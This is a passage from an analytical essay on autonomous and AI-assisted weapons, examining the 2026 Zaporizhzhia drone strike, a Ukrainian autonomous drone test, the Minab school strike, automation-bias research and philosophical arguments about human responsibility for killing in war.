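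Some development happens outside the established arms industry. The CSIS study of Russian drones describes the Molniya as a product of rapid experiments by civilian engineers. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the AI company announced in September 2026 that it had disrupted a Russian group using Anthropic's coding tool to try to build a fully autonomous swarm of FPV drones.

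### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a few days after Beskrestnov's warning, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, wrote that the attacks had been going on since morning and that one had injured three people (Цензор.НЕТ, *РФ від ранку атакує АЗС у Запоріжжі*, 2026). That evening the emergency service reported two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (Шподарева, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, 2026). In these first statements, officials attributed the strike to a Russian drone but did not say how it had found its target.

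A small drone began to descend steeply towards a petrol station, but it hit the wall of a building next to it and exploded. Three people had died by the time the New York Times published an investigation seven weeks later. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an account of the investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

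Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that nobody was steering the drone that struck the city. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found pictures of terrain, which would have let the drone keep to its programmed course, and code that they said showed what kinds of targets it had learned to recognize, including propane tanks.

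The missing antenna does not by itself show that the drone chose its own target. As Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without one could be flying a programmed route to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The claim that this drone chose something for itself depends on its code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system's makers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. The code is not public, so outsiders have to rely on such descriptions.

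The evidence has other gaps. The two drones whose wreckage reporters saw had failed to explode in other attacks, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Bondar, whose hit-rate estimate appears above, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. The drone hit a wall, so the investigators had to infer from the code and from what stood at the station that it was aiming at the propane tanks.

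It seems very likely that no human steered the drone, and fairly likely that its software was homing in on something it had recognized. Beskrestnov had publicly described the same modification before the deaths at the station, so Ukrainian officials did not invent it afterwards to explain them.

### The station or the area

Accounts of the strike differ on what the operators chose. Meduza says an operator programs such a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks its final target there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also says the operators directed it to a particular station. But Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece, says only that they programmed it to travel "toward the area" and that the software selected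 the object. Outlook India gives one version in its summary and the other in its text.

How much of the attack a human decided depends on the version. If the operators chose the station, they settled the place and the object before launch, and the software only had to find the aim point, the part of the target to hit. This is close to what a land-attack Tomahawk does with its stored picture. The drone would then count as semi-autonomous, at least if it could attack nothing outside the station.

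Suppose instead that the operators chose only an area containing five petrol stations, and sent the drone to hit a propane tank somewhere in it. No one would know which station was in danger until the drone began its dive. The drone would then be an autonomous weapon, and its operators would be in the same position as the crew hunting any tank in a square.

The versions can be told apart by what the drone would have done if the tanks at that station had been removed the day before. The operators had chosen the station if the drone would have crashed into it anyway, but not if it would have flown on to the next station with a tank. Similarly, the versions can be told apart by whether a drone attacks or ignores a suitable tank it passes on the way to its destination. The recovered code may well contain the answer, but no published account gives it.

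The version in which the operators chose the station has better support. All these accounts go back to the same New York Times investigation, and the closest summaries of it refer to a specific station. The word "area" probably came from loose paraphrase. However, Beskrestnov's examples of the locomotive and the warehouse do describe Russian drones searching an area.

In either version, people had also chosen the kind of object to attack. Somebody collected or generated images of propane tanks and trained the software to recognize them. According to local officials cited by Rzeczpospolita, the targets of the Russian tests included fuel pumps, propane tanks and petrol stations as well as military sites. Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026) describes a continuing campaign against petrol stations later that month. Russian troops had already sent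 V2Us against stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*. People therefore decided to attack places where civilians buy fuel, whatever the software did in the last few seconds. Different people probably made different parts of that decision, since the person who trains the software need not be the one who launches the drone.

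Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The same is true of anyone who shells a petrol station. If the operators chose that station, they chose a place where people were likely to be, and an exploding propane tank would have endangered those people too. The software, or the way it steered, did change which people died, though neither the operators nor the machine had picked the wall.

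### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine appears to have used much more autonomous drones about two years earlier. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a test near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, which the technology site Ars Technica also covered. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organized by the Ukrainian embassy.

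In the account retold by Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to an assigned stretch of the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to full autonomy, which their makers called "Terminator" mode, searching the area and attacking whatever their recognition software detected. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Afterwards, people flew ordinary drones over the area to see what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy on what they found: "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

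The people who launched these drones had chosen a place and a time but had specified almost nothing about the target. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The software must still have had some description of a target, because it had to distinguish a soldier or a truck from a tree. It determined which objects matching that description to attack, when, and whether to attack at all.

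If the account is accurate, the people decided less than in Zaporizhzhia, but the result was closer to what they wanted. They wanted anything in that area dead, and the drones killed soldiers there. Such a broad instruction is easy to follow on a stretch of front where nearly everyone is an enemy soldier. It would also cover a surrendering soldier or a medic treating the wounded, and a crew without video could not notice either.

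The account is hard to verify. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published footage of the attack or other proof of what the drones did. According to Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, Kokhanovskyy was not there, and a unit he did not name ran the test. Tom's Hardware dates the test to 2024, whereas Главком places it during "the Ukrainian counteroffensive", which usually refers to the summer and autumn of 2023.

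The inspection flights don't prove that the drones killed the soldiers or wrecked the truck. Fighting around Bakhmut had been heavy, so the bodies and the wreck could have been there before the drones arrived, or another weapon could have hit them between the test and the inspection. Pictures from just before the test would help rule this out, but none are public. If each drone hit one target, the two soldiers and the truck account for only three of the ten drones. The other seven may have missed, found nothing, or attacked something the inspection did not record. Judging whether the system worked would require knowing which.

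Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a commercial reason to advertise what they can do. But he was admitting to something Ukrainian rules forbid, at an event his own government's embassy had arranged, and he described the result modestly. Something like the test probably took place, though the claim that it killed anyone rests on one man's account of what others found.

The test did not lead to regular use. Kokhanovskyy blamed the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, thought human control was still the more effective way to fight. However, Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo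 Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Before the Bakhmut account, an attack in Libya in 2020 was usually cited as the possible first autonomous killing. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive, had pursued retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

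The report does not establish that a machine hunted down and killed soldiers by itself, though many people read it that way. It mentions remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together as the attackers, without saying which of them hit what. Its remark about the missing data link describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but an operator can also fly the same drone and choose the target. As Главком notes, the report only raised the possibility of autonomous use, and nobody confirmed a death. Even if a Kargu-2 did kill someone, showing that no person had selected the victim would require flight records or a witness from the launching side.

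### The three cases compared

| | What people fixed | What the machine fixed | Could anyone recall it? | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The kind of object, through training, and probably the particular station | Probably only the aim point; also the station, if the operators gave just an area | No, if it lacked an antenna as investigators say | Good that nobody steered it, fair that it chose its aim point. Ukrainian investigators examined the computer, but the code is not public and Russia has confirmed nothing |
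| Near Bakhmut, 2023 or 2024 | A stretch of the front, the time, and an instruction to attack anything found there | Which soldiers and vehicles, the moment of each attack, and whether to attack at all | No, once the search had begun | Weak to fair. One named source, who was absent and sells drones; no footage |
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown; possibly nothing, if an operator was flying the drone | Unknown | Weak. A UN panel described what the drone could do, and nobody has confirmed an autonomous attack or a death |

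## Does a person who approves a strike still make the decision?

Nobody could call off the drones in Zaporizhzhia or near Bakhmut after they were launched. But in most strikes that software helps plan, a person still has to approve the proposed target before anyone fires. Armed forces often point to that approval as evidence that a human made the decision. It shows that a human could have stopped the attack, but a person can approve something without deciding it. For example, a manager who signs two hundred expense claims in an afternoon has probably decided very few of them, because the manager knows only what the forms say about the trips.

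### Killing from far away

People worried about killing from a distance long before advisory software existed. In *On Killing* (1995), the psychologist and former US Army officer Dave Grossman ranked ways of killing by the distance between killer and victim, from knives to aerial bombing, and argued that people's reluctance to kill weakens as the distance grows. He reported finding no psychiatric trauma among people who killed from the greatest ranges, such as bomber crews, who see a map reference and perhaps a fire.

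The crew of a large military drone may sit on another continent and still feel that they have killed somebody, because their cameras bring them closer to the target than a bomber crew ever was. Williams called this combination "distant intimacy". The crew may watch a man for days and learn when his children leave for school. After the strike they often keep the camera on the place to count the dead, and they see who comes to collect the bodies.

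Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is well below the rates usually reported for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, but it is more than Grossman's account would predict for people no enemy could reach. Otto and Webber (2013) found that Air Force drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft had similar rates of mental health diagnoses, after adjusting for differences such as age. Both results may understate the problem, since a diagnosis can end a flying career. But drone crews also work long and irregular shifts, so killing does not account for all their distress.

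Distress doesn't prove that someone made a decision, either. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road may feel guilty for life without having chosen anything. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US naval officer, thinks people who use autonomous weapons may feel responsible for the machine's killings, much as a company commander feels responsible for what a Marine does out of sight. By contrast, other writers had suggested that such weapons would spare soldiers "moral injury", the damage to the conscience from doing, seeing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Alexander's argument is theoretical, and no survey of such users supports it yet.

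So the feeling of having chosen a death is an unreliable guide to whether someone did choose it. By watching for days, the drone crew gathers its own evidence, which gives it some chance of noticing if a commander names the wrong man. An officer who receives a line in a list, with coordinates and a recommended weapon, may be much nearer to the target but have no such chance.

### Taking advice from a machine

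Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on the machine's bad advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a program's advice even when the program is more accurate than they are.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants beforehand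 that mistakes could kill children. They did not reveal that the robot's opinions were random and would contradict participants half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

Before hearing the robot, people were right in 72.1% of rounds. When it contradicted them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and in 61.9% of cases their choice about killing was the opposite of what their first answer implied. Their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%, close to chance. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, but people who rated it more intelligent changed their answers more often.

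"Overtrust" may be a little harsh. The participants were unsure of their initial choices, with an average confidence of 55 out of 100. Those who changed their answers had averaged 49, and those who kept them 66. They also had good reason to think that the robot was giving an honest, independent assessment. When two equally good observers disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so switching half the time does not reduce accuracy on average, and the participants' rate of 58.3% is not far above half. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was any good, for which they had no evidence.

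An officer who approves strikes can easily make the same assumption. Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right, because in many real decisions nobody finds out in time. The researchers did not try to reproduce military procedure, though, and a participant's memory of a symbol is a poor substitute for an intelligence file.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on the subject, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among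 those who knew most. A short briefing on what AI can do might therefore make an officer worse at using it.

Few of these people had any military training, and until recently few researchers had run such tests on people who did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample. The researchers had reason to expect either more or less automation bias among the cadets. Officers under pressure to act fast might rely on a machine, but the academy also teaches cadets about AI and life-and-death decisions. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what it deserved.

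The main addition from newer work is that over-reliance now looks more like something training or selection can reduce than a fixed feature of human minds. But the evidence is thin. The cadets were volunteers, 44.6% of those invited, who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey in return for 0.1% of a course's points. They took it in May 2025, about two years after the public did, when people had seen much more of AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The cadets also answered at a desk, in conditions very different from those of a tired officer with forty targets to clear before dawn.

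Two 2025 studies of military participants asked how people see their own part in the decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, people who received ethical advice from a robot often dismissed it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and none reported following it blindly. This is weak evidence, because people swayed by the advice would probably also give their own reasons. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) examined choices instead. Cadets played drone operators who had to weigh enemies against bystanders, sometimes with an aggressive AI adviser and sometimes with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted with the adviser, and they rated themselves less responsible when they had an adviser. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases. Apparently,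 people can feel strongly that they are the ones acting even while an adviser affects what they do.

Better software may make the human check weaker. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. Its reviewers know it is often wrong, so they stay alert and catch 90, and 10 bad strikes go ahead. A better program proposes only 10 wrong targets, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 2, so 8 bad strikes go ahead. In this example the better program still saves lives, but its reviewers prevent only 2 bad strikes instead of 90, even though they follow the same procedure and sign the same approval.

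### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much the human contributes to the outcome. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's recommendation is known. If the recommendation always predicts the outcome, the human has added nothing of their own.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and let Z be whether the attack on it goes ahead. The human share is then

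share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z),

where H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when Y is known. Suppose that half of all objects end up attacked, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and that the human follows the machine 95% of the time, whichever way it classifies the object. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits,

and the human share is 0.29.

| How often the human follows the machine | Human share |
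| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Douer and Meyer then calculated how often a rational operator should follow the machine. In their model, the operator and the machine have separate sources of information, such as a camera and a radar, and each has a certain sensitivity in telling targets from other objects. The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero at three times. The operator in this model knows exactly how good the machine is and never gets tired or hurried. The share can therefore be low without any bias, because a rational operator with much poorer information will nearly always follow the machine's recommendation.

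The operator's share is also the same whether they must approve each attack or can only stop it, provided the model ignores time pressure, which is another reason not to read much into the loop labels. The share rises if the operator's values differ from those of the people who set the machine's threshold. For example, an operator who cares far more than the designers did about avoiding civilian deaths will overrule the machine often enough to make a significant difference. When the operator and designers differed more than tenfold in how readily they would classify something as a target, even an operator with much poorer information than the machine contributed 40–50%.

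The measure has a serious flaw because it credits the operator with whatever the machine's advice doesn't predict. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets the full score of 1. One who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly. An operator who checks every object independently and is always right also scores 0 if the machine is always right too. In Holbrook's experiment, the participants' final answers matched the robot's opinion in roughly 79% of rounds. If those answers were about evenly divided between enemies and civilians, the human share was about 0.75, which seems high given that the participants' accuracy collapsed when a robot giving random advice contradicted them.

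A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a high score doesn't rule out a problem. Testing what the operator does when the machine is wrong would be more informative. Airports run a similar test by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that their screeners see. A headquarters could add a few known mistakes, such as a working hospital, to the target lists in an exercise and count how many its reviewers reject.

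### The Patriot shootdowns

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies whatever flies towards it, and it can fire by itself or wait for its crew's approval.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery itself. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British defence ministry's 2004 report found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so it could not easily compare its picture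 of the airspace with anyone else's. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not order anyone to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

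A human approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, while on Scharre's account nobody approved the one that killed White. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the people who fired at the Tornado wanted to stop a missile and had no way of seeing that there was none. They had a minute and one source of information, so all they could really decide was whether to believe the display.

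Trusting the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it isn't always safer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported the airliner descending towards them while the system's data showed it climbing.

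### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports Amnesty International's finding, based on satellite images, that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, but US Central Command, which ran the campaign, still listed the building as part of the military site. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill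 Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Suspicion immediately fell on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the command used to plan its strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who described Maven as combining radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture, then working out which unit could best strike each target and how. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's AI model Claude did within Maven. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications, whereas *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes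 it as scanning and summarizing documents.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts. The site would have been on a list of fixed targets that the command had compiled over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. Their information was old, but they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

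Accounts of the Pentagon's investigation that emerged months later are more critical of the software, or at least of how people used it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, again from Bloomberg, that some of the command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. In a statement quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

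EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so there was no official account to settle the matter.

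These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People most likely put the site on the list and failed to correct it, the software passed on their error in a form that looked clean and current, and other people approved the target partly because they thought the software would have detected any error. The staff and the company could each believe that checking the old intelligence was someone else's job. There is no good evidence that an AI system picked out a school by itself. Maven's reported accuracy of roughly 60% in identifying objects has little bearing here, because the building's coordinates were already on file.

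The missiles hit the place their users had chosen. But whoever gave the final approval presumably meant to destroy a military building, and could not have learned that it was a school without looking outside the system. In Douer and Meyer's terms, that person had no independent source, and so could have refused the strike only for a reason unrelated to the children in the school.

The pace made it less likely that anyone would look. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven had earlier needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If each group worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, the old cell would have 48 hours of staff time for each target, and the new one about 29 minutes. Much of the old work was no doubt clerical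 and is no loss. But the 29 minutes have to cover all the work on a target, and far fewer people might happen to remember a note from 2019.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such targets is "exceedingly small". Reports of this kind can be exaggerated. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza to find suspected fighters, were probably wrong to describe officers approving its suggestions within seconds. They think the results reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. If they are right, whoever set that level made a large part of each decision weeks before the officer at the screen saw a name.

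### The intention gap

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks better review would not be enough. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion* (2026), he argues that nobody really understands the inner workings of these systems, so people approve their output without understanding how the systems produced it. He calls the problem an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its human users intend.

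This differs from plain error. Suppose a program ranks a house first on a list, with a score of 94%, and the officer takes this to mean that the house is very probably a command post. The program has learned that houses where many phones appear at night tend to be command posts, and this house belongs to a midwife. The score doesn't show the officer why the house was ranked first. If the program had displayed its reason, the officer might have rejected it in seconds. An officer who approves the strike accepts the program's conclusion but only imagines the reasoning behind it.

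On what is known so far, Minab seems a poor example of the scenario Maoz warned about, although *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, calls it close to that scenario. The wrong entry in the database was readable, and anyone who had compared it with a recent photograph could have seen the error. Even a complete understanding of Maven's inner workings would not have taken the school off the list. The error came from an outdated record, a problem armies had long before they had AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

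Maoz's worry is more justified for targets that only a program inferred, such as the midwife's house. Because no human record supports these targets, the person approving the strike can compare a photograph only with the program's own conclusion.

### Are people any better at this?

Some writers think that people who worry about human control overrate humans. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine could in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was sure. It would feel no fear or wish for revenge, and it would not distort new information to fit what it already believed, as the Vincennes crew seems to have done. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

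The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics judge the machine inferior to a human who deliberates, feels compassion and understands the value of the life at stake. Real soldiers decide when they are exhausted, frightened and biased, and some are cruel. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that keeping a human in the loop will sometimes produce worse results, and that the appearance of control can distract people from more useful measures.

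Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to Heller in 2025, objecting that this argument compares real soldiers, with all their failings, to machines that have mostly only been promised. Human failings also remain when a machine takes over, because people choose its data, thresholds and targets. In earlier work, Schwarz and Renic questioned whether removing emotion helps. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic, and its organizers took care to keep the hesitation of the people who carried it out from interfering.

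The first objection is fair but will not hold forever, since machines improve and people can test them. The second is harder to escape, and Minab illustrates it, because the software there worked with a human mistake. The third does not refute Arkin, who never proposed a machine that kills whomever it is told to. But it identifies a risk that a comparison of error rates would miss, which is that a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would also carry out a criminal order more reliably.

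In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), the former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos begins his defence of human judgment with a failure of his own. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

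No AI was involved, but Ramos was in much the same position as an officer with a list from Maven. He approved a target that others had found, on evidence that all pointed the same way and that he could not check himself. He accepts that a system able to flag contradictions between the reports might have helped him. He still wants a person to make the final decision in close combat, because machines there compare patterns and cannot judge what a crouching child is doing. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in emptier places, such as the open ocean. His own story is awkward evidence for this view, since experienced people judged the scene and got it wrong, but it does show that he made a decision. He had weighed the reports, knew the men who made them, and could explain afterwards what he had believed and why.

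Arkin's side and its critics usually compare a human with a machine, but most armies now use the two together, and the combination can perform differently from either alone. In Holbrook's first experiment, advice from a robot that was right half the time lowered people's accuracy from 72% to about 63%. With a good adviser, the combination could easily have done better than either alone. Nobody has published a comparable figure for officers and the software that now proposes their targets.

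## Is it the commander or the machine that kills?

Suppose the tank-hunting drone attacked only enemy tanks that were still fighting, and killed fewer bystanders than any human crew would have. Many people would still feel that something was wrong with sending it to kill the soldiers inside. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to explain this feeling. They call an objection to autonomous weapons "deontological" if it would count even when the weapons achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties on every side. Lower error rates cannot answer such an objection, but anyone who raises it has to say exactly what the wrong is. Most attempts to do so start from an essay that the American philosopher Thomas Nagel published during the Vietnam War.

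### Aiming at a person

Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972) tries to explain why some acts in war are wrong even if they would save more lives than they take. It argues that hostility is a relation between people, so an attacker must direct it at the victim because of something about the victim. Whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject", in a way that the victim could recognize.

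Nagel's rough test is whether the attacker could justify the attack to the victim's face. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender, because that uses them to put pressure on someone else. Nagel also objected to weapons such as flamethrowers, which are so cruel that they attack the man rather than the soldier.

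The principle still allows very impersonal killing. A gunner shelling a trench does not know who is in it, and fires at each of them for the same reason, that they are enemy soldiers. So "aimed at him" cannot require the attacker to pick out a man for reasons that apply to him alone. Sparrow finds the respect in the rule of distinction itself. An attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant has already granted that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges a fellow human being.

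### A killer or a tool

Sparrow builds an argument against autonomous weapons on this foundation and then takes much of it apart. In outline, it runs:

1. Killing someone in war is compatible with respect only if the killer relates to the victim as a person, and acknowledges whatever makes the victim a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody relates to the victim in this way.
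3. So killing with an autonomous weapon is disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

The second premise is the weak one, as Sparrow recognizes. It treats the robot as the killer, which is odd if the robot is not a moral agent. We could equally well call the robot a tool with which an officer tries to kill people without knowing which ones. The relation that matters would then be between the officer and the dead, much as it is when someone launches a cruise missile or lays a mine. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why the robot would not be.

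Sparrow therefore faces a dilemma. If the robot does the killing, no human intention reaches the victim, but present robots do not seem to be the sort of thing that could be a killer. If the robot is a tool, it carries the officer's intention, and the argument counts against the robot only if it also counts against weapons that armies have used for generations.

Someone could accept the second result and reject mines as well. Sparrow notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines instead of less uneasy about robots. Most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because the mines harm civilians, often years after a war, and not because they insult soldiers.

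Comparing autonomous weapons with older ones also hides a change in who does what. A general who orders a battalion to destroy the tanks on a road knows the people who will die only by description. Nobody thinks this makes the killing disrespectful, perhaps because a gunner will look at a particular tank and decide to fire. An autonomous weapon replaces the gunner, so the general's description is all that any human contributes. Calling the weapon a tool is correct but incomplete, because it treats the general as having also made the gunner's decision to fire on a particular tank.

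How much this matters depends on what the gunner contributed. A gunner who fires at a warm shape on a night sight may, like the drone, not think about the crew at all. But the gunner could have noticed a white flag, and the respect Sparrow describes seems to consist largely in being open to such facts. If so, an officer can show some of that respect in advance by refusing to launch where people may be surrendering.

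### When does a tool stop transmitting?

Sparrow does not dismiss the strong argument entirely. The more a weapon's advocates praise it for making complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that it connects killer and killed directly enough. Even if the weapon is not a moral agent, it may have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interfere with the "transmission" of intention. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow makes the related argument that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does.

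Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine can occupy this middle position. They think it could break the connection between the commander and the victim only if it were a full moral agent. But a full moral agent could recognize what makes the victim a legitimate target, so the respect would no longer be missing.

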